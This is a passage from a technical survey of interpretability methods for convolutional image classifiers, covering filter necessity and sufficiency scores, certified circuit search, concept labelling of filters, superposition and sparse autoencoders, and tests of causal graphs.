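Xuan and colleagues want to know both whether a class needs a filter and whether the filter is enough for it. (They point out that CexCNN covers only necessity.) For a set $S$ of the filters $F$ in one layer, they define

$$E_N(S)=\frac{p(F)-p(F\setminus S)}{p(F)},\qquad E_S(S)=\frac{p(S)}{p(F)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the class with only the listed filters working. $E_N$ is the fraction of the probability lost when $S$ goes, and $E_S$ is the fraction that $S$ retains alone.

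A filter's necessity and sufficiency together show whether another filter can stand in for it. Suppose filters A and B each contribute 0.8, and the probability of a 3 is the larger of the two contributions. Then A has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. If the probability were the smaller of the two, A would have a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

Besides these individual scores, the paper's method, SUNY, calculates Shapley values for $E_N$ and $E_S$, again by sampling. If every filter in the layer took part in both calculations, the two results would be identical. The necessity calculation measures the loss when A leaves a working set, and the sufficiency calculation measures the gain when A joins the rest of that set. These are the same number, and it has the same weight in both averages.

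The final scores differ because SUNY screens the filters first. It calculates necessity values only for filters with relatively high individual necessity, leaving all the others on, and sufficiency values only for filters with relatively high individual sufficiency, leaving the others off. A filter that fails a screening scores zero for that property. A and B each have an individual necessity of 0, so the necessity screening would normally exclude them before the Shapley calculation could detect that they matter together. Removing filters one at a time has the same flaw. Both filters would pass the sufficiency screening, and each would score 1/2 for sufficiency.

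It is less certain whether they would pass it in a real network. Turning off 511 of the 512 filters in VGG16's last convolutional layer gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. A filter may therefore have low individual sufficiency because of this unusual input rather than because it lacks useful information.

SUNY uses its scores as weights to combine the layer's feature maps into two saliency maps. It can also treat image regions as the causes, by enlarging a feature map into a mask and covering either the marked region or everything else. In a photograph of a dog sled, Xuan and colleagues find the sled necessary and the dog sufficient. Covering the sled leaves the dog in view, so both labels can be strictly true only if the rest of the picture lowers the probability of the class. The labels are better read as degrees, meaning that covering the sled lowers the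 probability a lot and the dog alone retains a lot of it.

### Searching for a circuit

A ranking does not show which filters would work by themselves. Circuit search looks for such a set directly by starting with the whole network and taking out whatever it can spare:

1. List the network's components in some order.
2. Switch off the next component on the list.
3. If the behaviour survives, leave the component off. Otherwise, switch it back on.
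4. Repeat until the end of the list.

Researchers call this procedure greedy because it never reconsiders a removal. Unlike the method of Ahmad and colleagues, it keeps removed components off during all later tests. If the search tries A first, the score stays at 4, so the search removes A. Silencing B would then lower the score to 0, so B stays. The circuit is {B}, which is correct as a sufficient set.

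The search would have returned {A} if it had tried B first. It finds one working set without indicating that another exists. The search in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) works back from the last layers and takes the filters within each layer in a fixed order based on their labels, so which of two interchangeable filters ends up in the circuit depends on how they were numbered.

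One also has to define "the behaviour survives". For classifiers, Hadad and colleagues usually require the logit of the correct class to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of its value in the full network. This rules out large increases in that logit as well as large decreases, but it does not limit the other logits, so another class could still overtake the correct one and change the network's answer.

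### Four grades of minimality

A circuit should be small, but "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, from the weakest to the strongest:

- In a quasi-minimal circuit, there is at least one component whose removal breaks the behaviour.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks it.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components breaks it.
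- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any circuit that works.

They illustrate the differences with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Six components feed an exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

Two equal signals cancel in an XOR, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The network therefore outputs $x_2$. A circuit works if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

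The set {$v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$} works and is locally minimal, because removing any one component changes the output. It isn't subset-minimal, because removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves a set that still works. The set {$v_2$, $v_4$} works because $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$, and it is subset-minimal because neither component works alone. The smallest circuit, however, is {$v_1$}.

Hadad and colleagues give {$v_1$, …, $v_5$} as an example of the weakest grade and describe $v_1$ as its only essential component. This is a mistake, because removing any one of the five changes the output, which makes the set locally minimal as well. The full network of six is a better example, since removing $v_6$ does not affect the output but removing $v_1$ does.

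In general, repeated greedy passes guarantee only local minimality. With $n$ components, they may take on the order of $n^2$ tests, while a single pass takes $n$. A binary search, which removes whole stretches of the list at once, needs about $\log n$ tests but guarantees only quasi-minimality. None of these procedures finds pairs that cancel, such as $v_2$ and $v_3$. Filters can also cancel if one supports a class and an identical one opposes it equally strongly.

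Senthil Kumar measured how many unnecessary connections remain after a careful search. He tested every subset of the connections in each of 19 small language-model circuits, none with more than 13 connections. Eleven circuits had no smaller subset that worked. In the worst of the others, the search had kept 12 connections where 3 were enough. This check is infeasible for large circuits because each additional connection doubles the number of subsets.

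A single greedy pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit if the test of behaviour is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller working one without some component $c$. When the search tested $c$, the other components still present included that smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have worked without $c$, and the search would have removed it. The rule for A and B is monotonic, but the XOR network is not, since adding $v_2$ to the working circuit {$v_1$} breaks it.

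Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest possible. To get closer to the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Under the larger-of-two rule, {A, B} is a blocking set, but neither {A} nor {B} is. Any working circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set. If the test is monotonic, the smallest set that meets this requirement is a smallest possible circuit, here {A} or {B}. Under the smaller-of-two rule, {A} and {B} are each blocking sets, so the circuit needs both filters.

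The blocking set {A, B} shows that the filters are alternatives, which the circuit itself does not. But finding such sets requires testing filters in groups. Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three in a digit classifier with no convolutional layers and only a few dozen units. This took thousands of checks per image, which they split among 14 processes. Stopping at groups of three gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and in some runs the greedy circuit was that size.

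### Certifying a circuit over a region

A circuit that agrees with the network on three photographs may disagree after a tiny change to one of them. Hadad and colleagues therefore require agreement everywhere in a region around each image. If $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ the circuit and $k$ the correct class, the requirement is

$$|f_G(z)_k-f_C(z)_k|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } |z_p-x_p|\le\epsilon \text{ at each pixel } p,$$

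where $x$ is the original image. The region contains infinitely many images, so no amount of sampling can establish this.

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the values of the network's units over the whole region, carrying them forward to the output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and tries again. Verifiers normally examine one network, so they join the full network and the circuit into a larger network with a shared input and two sets of logits. The verifier then checks whether any input in the region makes the two logits for class $k$ differ by more than $\delta$. If it proves that none does, the circuit has a certificate.

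Suppose that both logits range from 3 to 9 over the region but never differ by more than 0.5 on the same image. Separate limits for the two networks would allow a difference of 6. Joining the networks through their shared input lets the verifier account for how the logits change together.

The greedy search can use this check in place of a test on samples. In the first experiment, Hadad and colleagues set removed filters to zero and built one circuit for each batch of three images from the same class. They also built circuits by ordinary sampling, then checked those circuits over the same regions. The figures below are averages for the networks in which they searched for filters.

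| Task | Filters in the network | Filters in the sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that passed | Filters in the certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| German traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

TaxiNet predicts a number for steering an aircraft, so its tolerance applies to that number rather than to a logit. Each sampled circuit took less than a quarter of a second.

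Every certified circuit passed because the method accepts a removal only if the resulting circuit passes. The sampled circuits' failures are more informative, as is the small number of extra filters needed to avoid them (fewer than three for CIFAR-10 and less than one for traffic signs). A sampled circuit can evidently be fragile even when it is almost the right size.

How fragile the circuits appear depends on the test. For CIFAR-10, reducing the largest allowed pixel change from 0.015 to 0.007 raised the share that passed from 46.5% to 73.7%. In the digit classifier, only 19.2% of sampled circuits kept the logit within the tolerance. When both the search and the check instead required the correct class to stay ahead of the next-highest class by at least half the original margin, 73% passed. Many of the failures under the logit test may therefore be changes in confidence that would not alter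 the predicted class.

The second experiment used a verifier to test circuits against different replacement values for the removed filters. The circuit processes the original image, while the full network processes a slightly altered copy and supplies the responses of the missing filters. The verifier covers every altered copy in the region. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the circuits that the search found by setting filters to zero passed, compared with 33.3% of those it found by using averages. These percentages exclude the 31% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the verifier ran out of time. The true figure for zeros is between about 32% and 63%, depending on how many of those cases would have passed.

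The certified CIFAR-10 circuits in this experiment kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average and took 90 minutes each to compute. They were much larger than the other experiment's circuits mainly because the tolerance was 0.1 instead of 2.0, so the two experiments don't give competing estimates of how many filters the network needs.

These circuits can also leave out a filter that is essential for a class. The replacement responses come from an almost identical image, so they contain nearly all the information in the originals and can support the same answer. In one run on the digit classifier, which combined both kinds of check, the search removed every component and the test still passed. Hadad and colleagues excluded that case. Wider regions gave larger circuits, which fits this explanation. The average certified circuit in the digit classifier grew from 11.3 units to 23.2 as the largest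 pixel change rose from 0.005 to 0.05.

The guarantee of subset-minimality has a similar gap. Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it covers both altered inputs and replacement values, the replacement region contains the input region, and the network's responses are "closed under concatenation". This last condition means that if one image produces some response in A and another image produces some response in B, a single image must be able to produce both. The condition fails if A and B are exact duplicates, because they always respond equally and no image can give 4 in one and 1 in the other. The proof therefore doesn't cover exact duplicates, which are the filters that stand in for one another most completely.

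Anani and colleagues use "certified" for a different guarantee, that the choice of components stays the same after limited changes to the sample of images. They tested it on a much larger network, ResNet-101, by running each circuit in isolation on ImageNet and on shifted versions of the data, and repeating the search on the shifted data to see whether it found the same structure. The certificate from Hadad and colleagues, unlike this one, guarantees that the circuit's logit stays close to the network's after an invisible change to a photograph, but it covers only the three images in a batch and does not establish which filters another batch would select.

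### Rankings, sets and graphs

Apart from the certificates, these methods all summarise the network's outputs for every combination of filters switched on or off. The one-filter test uses only the combinations with a single filter off. Responsibility depends on how many other filters must be off before switching off a given filter changes the output. The Shapley value averages a filter's effect over all combinations, and circuit search looks for a small set of filters that still works with the rest switched off.

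For a very small network, one could record the result for every combination of filters. Ahmad and colleagues' timings imply roughly 1,000 runs of LeNet per second, so testing all 4.2 million combinations of its convolutional filters on 100 images would take about five days. The results would give exact responsibilities, Shapley values and smallest circuits for those images. The CIFAR-10 network has only 72 filters, but they have nearly $5\times10^{21}$ combinations, so some approximation is unavoidable.

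The approximations differ widely in how much computation they need. A greedy search with ordinary sampling needs the least, at about one test per filter. Neuron Shapley needs millions of evaluations for a large network, but it still runs on one with 17,000 filters. Certification took about 41 seconds per filter in the CIFAR-10 network. At that rate, ResNet18's 3,904 filters would take 45 hours for a single batch, and the actual time would be much longer because verification gets harder as networks grow.

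CexCNN, SUNY and Neuron Shapley rank filters, but the user must still choose a cut-off. Circuit search finds a set of filters that works without the others, at least on the images tested. Drawing the network's own connections between these filters turns the set into a graph, but those connections are untested unless the search also removes them individually. Neither a ranking nor such a graph can represent "A or B", which a correct explanation of the toy network must include.

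## What the retained filters encode

A causal graph may list filter 7 in LeNet's second layer as critical for the digit 3, but neither the filter's number nor cutting its connections shows what it responds to. Ahmad and colleagues use heat maps to show roughly where in an image the evidence lies. To find out what the evidence is, other researchers match filters to words or split them into smaller units. Some then remove the named filters to check that the network uses them.

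### From a node to a heat map

To draw a picture for filter $i$, Ahmad and colleagues start with its critical parents, the filters in the previous layer that the graph connects to it. They apply the filter's weights to each parent's feature map and average the results:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{ji} * m_j,$$

where $J$ is the number of critical parents, $m_j$ is the map of parent $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the grid of weights that filter $i$ applies to it, and $*$ stands for sliding the grid over the map. They then enlarge the result to the size of the image and rescale its values to resemble probabilities. In some pictures, a red dot marks the peak, where the response is largest in absolute value. For filter 7 and the digit 3, the average covers three parents, filters 0, 2 and 4 in the first layer.

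The heat map differs from the filter's own feature map because the formula leaves out the bias, the activation function and every parent that isn't critical. In the earlier example with filters A, B and C, only A was critical. Suppose that at some position A contributes 1.0 to the next filter's sum, B contributes nothing, C contributes −2.0 and the bias is 0.3. The sum is −0.7, so the ReLU outputs 0, but the heat map is still 1.0 at that position because it includes only A.

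The location is also approximate. For a standard 224×224-pixel photograph, the feature maps in ResNet18's last block are 7×7, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels. Each cell's value also depends on a much larger area. In a fully connected layer, the formula gives one number per unit, so there is no spatial map to draw.

The published pictures include the critical filters in both of LeNet's convolutional layers for one correctly classified 3. In their supplement, Ahmad and colleagues report that on easy images the filters respond to different parts of the object, which for a digit are presumably different parts of its strokes. On hard images, which contain distracting objects or backgrounds, the responses gather in one region of the distraction. The wolf that ResNet18 misclassified is also a hard image, but the top two nodes for the wrong answer marked the animal's head and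 body separately. Ahmad and colleagues show a few selected images and do not report how often the pattern holds.

A heat map that peaks on an animal's head doesn't show which feature the filter detects. It could be pointed ears, fur, a dark eye on a pale face or the outline against the sky. The pictures for ResNet18 cover two ImageNet classes, and node 25 appears among the examples for both, but the heat maps don't show whether it detects the same feature in each. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to extract high-level abstractions that non-experts can interpret. They intend it for experts debugging a model, but experts also need to know what a filter detects before deciding whether the network should rely on it.

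### Matching filters to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, name a filter by comparing its responses with image regions that already have labels. Their dataset, Broden, combines several collections of labelled images and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the filter's response at every position.
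2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for each concept.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with each count summed over the images. Here are invented figures for one filter and the concept "ear":

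| Image | Marked by the filter | Labelled "ear" | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,800 | 400 | 2,600 |

The score is 400/2,600, or 0.15. Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they use the one with the highest score, so each filter gets at most one label.

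A threshold of 0.04 is low. If a filter marks 300 pixels, the concept covers 1,000 and 60 are in both, the score is 60/1,240, or 0.048. The filter passes even though 80% of the pixels it marks are outside the concept and it misses 94% of the concept. Scores are low partly because the procedure lets each filter mark only 0.5% of all positions. A colour that covers 5% of the pixels therefore can't score above 0.1, and one that covers more than 12.5% can't pass. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks ranked, which supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any single label.

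Raters also judged whether the labels described the image patches that activated each filter most. The test used an AlexNet trained on scenes and covered only filters for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The labels also depend on Broden's vocabulary. For example, the method labeled one filter "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A filter that detects a pattern Broden has no label for will score badly, however consistently it responds to that pattern.

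Harradon and colleagues doubted that individual activations have any special status, which matters for the choice of filters as nodes. In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the responses of AlexNet's 256 last-layer filters with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that a later layer could undo exactly. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the filters did. Individual filters are therefore much easier to name than arbitrary mixtures, although some other set of directions might be easier still.

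### Concepts spread over several filters

With 256 filters and more than a thousand concepts, a layer can't give every concept its own filter. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, therefore look for each concept in a weighted combination of filters. Their main input is Broden and a trained AlexNet. For each concept, they learn one weight $w_k$ per filter and predict the concept's region as

$$M=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}(m_k>T_k)\Big),$$

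where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 at positions where filter $k$ exceeds its threshold $T_k$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. A pixel belongs to the predicted region if $M$ is above one half. The score is again the IoU, now on images that they kept out of training, and the output is the list of weights.

The combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 91.6% in the first. Most of the exceptions had too few training images, which led to overfitting, or were objects that covered less than 1% of the picture. Fong and Vedaldi also limited the number of last-layer filters in each combination. Performance peaked at eight filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

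Single filters were also inconsistent. In many photographs containing a dog, the best filter for "dog" had no overlap with the dog, often because none of its responses passed the threshold. Showing only the images that activate a filter most strongly hides these cases, so Fong and Vedaldi recommend showing images from across the whole range of scores.

Many filters responded to several concepts. Filter 66, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It may detect a single pattern that English has no word for, so a filter with several labels doesn't necessarily have several functions.

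These results are a problem for causal graphs. If eight filters carry the evidence for an ear, cutting one filter's connections removes only part of that evidence, and the effect may be too small to pass a significance test. But Net2Vec does not show that the network uses those eight filters together. Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights separately from the network, and its next layer may combine the filters differently.

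### Generated pictures and automatic labels

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a technique that needs no labelled images and generates examples of what part of a network is looking for. For filter $j$, the generated picture is roughly

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\big[\bar m_j(x)-\lambda R(x)\big],$$

where $\bar m_j(x)$ is the filter's average response to the picture $x$, $R$ penalises unnatural pictures and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. *Learned Features*, an online textbook chapter, lists ways of keeping the result meaningful, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the picture before optimising it and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. In GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression from edges to textures, then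 patterns, then parts of objects.

The output is a picture that a person still has to interpret, and it can be incomplete. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* that the search finds only one local optimum. A filter that responds to both ears and wheels may therefore produce a picture of ears only.

Vision-language models can supply words for what a filter encodes. CLIP, the best known, converts images and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the image. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) explains how CLIP-Dissect uses this to label filters. The method takes a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words. CLIP scores every image against every word, and CLIP-Dissect picks the word whose scores best match the filter's responses, using a measure based on mutual information. It returns that word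 as the label, along with a similarity score.

Suppose a filter responds strongly to a husky in snow and a husky on grass, but weakly to a snowy road and a beach. CLIP gives "fur" high scores only for the two huskies, and "snow" high scores only for the husky in snow and the snowy road. The filter gets the label "fur" because the scores for that word match its responses. The label depends on which images are used, since both words would fit equally well without the husky on grass and the snowy road.

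CLIP-Dissect assigns every filter the closest word on its list, even when no word matches. *From Colors to Classes* therefore keeps only labels whose similarity score exceeds a threshold adapted to the network. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), which applies CLIP-Dissect to a model of infant learning, warns that some neurons match no human concept and that labelling can produce spurious names.

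Two methods from 2026 try to improve the candidates. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces a fixed word list with a loop in which a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it, and the filter's response guides the next proposal. This is closer to an experiment than matching recorded responses, because each guess leads to new pictures that can disprove it. The history of guesses can also reveal a filter that responds to unrelated concepts. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrastive examples to the pictures from which a vision-language model derives a label. For instance, if the pictures that most activate a filter all show wolves in snow, a picture of a wolf on grass that does not activate it would rule out "wolf". The experiments cover channels from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and include a medical case study on skin lesions.

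### Removing filters that have names

A label describes a correlation between a filter and a concept. A filter can respond reliably to snow without affecting the network's output, so showing that the network uses snow as evidence also requires intervening on the filter.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They labelled the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer by overlap with concepts that a segmentation program, rather than human annotators, had marked. The filters matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. A filter with a low overlap score can still be a useful detector. One filter detected aeroplanes, although no training label named them. Its overlap score (IoU) was only 0.09, but its peak response alone could separate ImageNet's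 two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

They then set each filter's output to zero in turn and measured how well the network still distinguished a given scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four filters whose removal did the most damage had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing groups of filters gave these results:

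| Filters removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four filters lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 17.4 percentage points, while removing 492 others lowered it by 3.7, so ablation alone doesn't explain the larger drop. The 20 most important filters are close to necessary for recognising this scene, since accuracy without them is near chance, and they are nearly sufficient within that layer. Bau and colleagues ranked the filters on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the ranking didn't simply fit the test images. The pattern held across the 365 scenes. Removing each scene's 20 most important filters lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, and removing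 the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points.

Together, a label and an ablation are stronger evidence than either alone, but the ablation doesn't fully test the label. The labels weren't used to select the filters, and removing the "snow" filter also removes its responses to everything other than snow. The loss of accuracy shows that the filter matters, but only the label suggests that it matters because of snow. This could be tested by comparing the loss on images of ski resorts with and without visible snow. If the loss were equally large on both, the label would be a poor description of the filter's role.

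Bau and colleagues also found that filters important to many scenes matched concepts better than filters important to one scene or none. A causal graph for a single class may therefore contain filters that are hard to name, especially if they matter only for that class. These filters could still be important to the class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy but can significantly reduce accuracy for some classes.

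*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* also tests labelled filters by intervention, but its labels are the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Besides silencing filters, it multiplies the responses of eight filters associated with a target class by 30, 50 or 70. This changed the network's prediction to the target in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. The rate was 58.9% when the target didn't have to be each selected filter's strongest class. The labels clearly carry causal information, but responses 30 times their usual size are far outside the normal range, so the test shows that the filters can change the output without showing how they affect it on ordinary photographs. A filter labelled "dog" may also detect ears, fur or grass.

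### Splitting a filter into part patterns

Labelling methods work poorly when one filter responds to several things, such as both the head and the neck of a horse. Zhang and colleagues split such filters into part patterns and make each pattern a node in an "explanatory graph". Ahmad and colleagues use the same term for their graph, but its nodes and edges are different.

Zhang and colleagues treat a feature map as a set of peaks, some caused by parts of the object and others by background noise. They work down from the highest convolutional layer. In each lower layer, they keep a peak as a pattern if its position is stable relative to patterns already found in the layer above. An edge records that stable relation. If pattern $V$ usually appears at $\mu_V$, and pattern $V'$ in the layer above usually appears at $\mu_{V'}$, then finding $V'$ at $p_{V'}$ in a new image predicts that $V$ will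 be near

$$p_{V'}+(\mu_V-\mu_{V'}).$$

Suppose a head pattern usually appears at (60, 50) and an ear pattern at (40, 20). In a new photograph, the head is at (100, 90), so the ear should be near (80, 60). If the ear's filter has peaks at (82, 61) and (150, 120), the first peak fits the ear pattern, and the second is from another pattern or is noise. In practice, each pattern has 15 neighbours in the layer above, and an iterative algorithm adjusts the neighbours and usual positions to fit the recorded feature maps. A VGG16 filter can have 20 or 40 patterns, depending on its layer.

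To test whether a node always marks the same part, Zhang and colleagues measured how much its distance from the head, back and tail of a bird varied between photographs. They expressed this variation as a fraction of the image's diagonal:

| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.085 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.135 | 0.086 | 36% |
| VGG16 | 0.140 | 0.064 | 54% |
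| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.194 | 0.107 | 45% |

The comparison favours the graph in two ways. The method selects patterns whose positions are stable, so it should do well on a measure of stability. The comparison also uses the top 500 nodes and the top 500 filters, but VGG16's graph can have about 61,000 nodes drawn from 2,048 filters, so the nodes can be chosen more selectively. A separate test avoids the first problem. A detector built from the nodes, given three labelled examples of an animal's head for each category, located heads in new photographs with an average error of 0.125 across about 30 kinds of animal. A similar detector that found its part patterns with supervision had an error of 0.134, and the best of the other methods had an error of 0.184.

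The edges represent stable relative positions between patterns, not causal effects. A head pattern and an ear pattern keep the same relative position because horses have ears on their heads, and would do so even if the connection between the two filters had a weight of zero. Zhang and colleagues switched off the responses that their strongest patterns didn't explain, but they passed the remaining responses to a network that reconstructs images, not to the classifier. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the later version of the work, defines edges in the same way.

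An experimenter could still use the nodes in a causal test, for example by setting a horse filter's responses to zero around the head but not the neck, then measuring the change in the logit. This would separate the head's contribution from the neck's, whereas cutting the filter's connections removes both. The test works only if the patterns occur in different places, and some filters mix features that can occur at the same position.

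### More features than filters

A polysemantic filter responds to several unrelated patterns, so its label in a causal graph is ambiguous. A filter that responds to dog ears and car wheels could be critical for both dogs and cars, and an edge shared by the two classes' graphs would not mean that the classes share any evidence. The effects of the filter's patterns on a single class may also cancel each other out.

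Superposition is the leading explanation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In a convolutional layer, the dimensions at one position are the filters' responses there. Suppose that two filters represent three features, each as a direction:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

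The first number in each pair is the first filter's response before the activation function, and the second is the second filter's. If only feature 2 is present, the responses are (−0.5, 0.87). A later layer can compute a feature's strength by multiplying each response by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products and applying a ReLU. For feature 2 the sum is 1, and for the others it is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The results are correct for all three features when only one is present. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the result for each is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition works best when features are so rare that they seldom occur together.

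Suppose an experimenter silences the second filter while only feature 2 is present. The responses become (−0.5, 0), and the later layer's readout is 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for features 2 and 3. The intervention has weakened feature 2 without removing it and produced a false signal for feature 3, so the measured effect on the logit combines both changes. To remove feature 2 without affecting the readout for feature 3, the experimenter would have to subtract feature 2's whole direction, which involves both filters.

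Polysemantic filters can also occur without superposition. If two filters represent two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), each filter responds to both features, but the directions are orthogonal and a rotation separates them. Shi and colleagues distinguish this case from superposition because only superposition involves more features than dimensions. In either case, a single filter responds to several features, so it is the wrong node for a graph of features.

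Sparse autoencoders try to recover the directions from recorded activations. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the usual form:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b_d)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d z-b_h,$$

where $h$ is a list of activations, such as all the filter responses at one position, and $\hat h$ is its reconstruction. $W_e$ and $W_d$ are learned weights, and $b_d$ and $b_h$ are learned offsets. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. Together the columns form a dictionary, with many more entries than $h$ has numbers. Training minimises

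$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, which encourages the autoencoder to represent each input with only a few of them. Harradon and colleagues used autoencoders that compressed a layer into a small set of concepts, whereas these autoencoders expand it.

The 2025 paper reports that earlier work on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, found dictionary features for object parts and textures. It also warns that the usual way of interpreting a feature, looking at the images or patches that activate it most, can fail if the feature doesn't depend on one place in the picture. Dictionary features therefore still need a labeling method, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* tests its labels on sparse-autoencoder features from CLIP models as well as on ordinary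 channels.

Cirillo and colleagues describe a method that modifies a convolutional network directly by inserting new layers in which separate channels replace a polysemantic one. After tuning, the modified network performed about as well as the original. This is useful if the aim is a more interpretable classifier, but similar performance doesn't establish that the two networks reach their answers in the same way.

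Dictionary features could serve as the nodes of a causal graph. To remove feature $k$, an experimenter would replace $h$ with $h-z_k d_k$, where $d_k$ is the feature's direction, and run the rest of the network. This preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, which replacing $h$ with a new reconstruction would not. The experimenter could then apply the same significance test to the logit as before, although false alarms are a bigger problem with more nodes.

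It is less clear that the dictionary's features are the ones the network uses. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training found real features. They also note that a feature can be described accurately in words without affecting the network's output, so a causal claim still requires an intervention. Even then, an autoencoder may split one of the network's features into several entries, and removing them one at a time could make each look unimportant, as can also happen with filters that substitute for one another.

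## Testing the graphs against the network

Ahmad and colleagues tested their graphs by repeating the search with weaker interventions, comparing their heat maps with those of other methods, and masking critical filters to see whether the network could still recognise the class. The graphs did well in all three tests, but some of that success follows from simple arithmetic or from the coarseness of the heat maps. Masking is the most direct test, but Ahmad and colleagues did not compare it with masking random filters. A 2026 study of a smaller network includes that comparison, although its method for choosing filters involved no causal test.

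### The same filters at every intervention strength

By default, the search sets $\beta$ to 0, which removes connections altogether. To test whether the strength of the intervention matters, Ahmad and colleagues ran the search 1,000 times with $\beta$ between roughly 0 and 0.5. They raised a midpoint from 0.01 to 0.5 in small steps, with ten runs at each step, and drew $\beta$ at random from within 0.01 of the midpoint. They did this for ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and the tiny ConvNeXt. Of the nodes that appeared in at least one run, 98% to 100% appeared in every run.

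They conclude that the method isn't sensitive to the strength of the intervention. The result supports this, but high agreement was likely from the start. In the last hidden layer, multiplying a connection's weight by $\beta$ changes the logit by

$$TE_j(x)=-(1-\beta)\,w_{kj}\,a_j(x),$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to class $k$ and $a_j(x)$ is the unit's response. With $\beta=0.5$, every effect is half as large as with full removal. The mean and the standard deviation both halve, so $t$ stays the same and the unit keeps its label. In earlier layers, ReLUs prevent the effects from being exactly proportional. (In the earlier example with filter A, halving the weight produced an effect of −1.7, compared with −3.0 for full removal.) The experiment does show that such distortions rarely change a filter's label.

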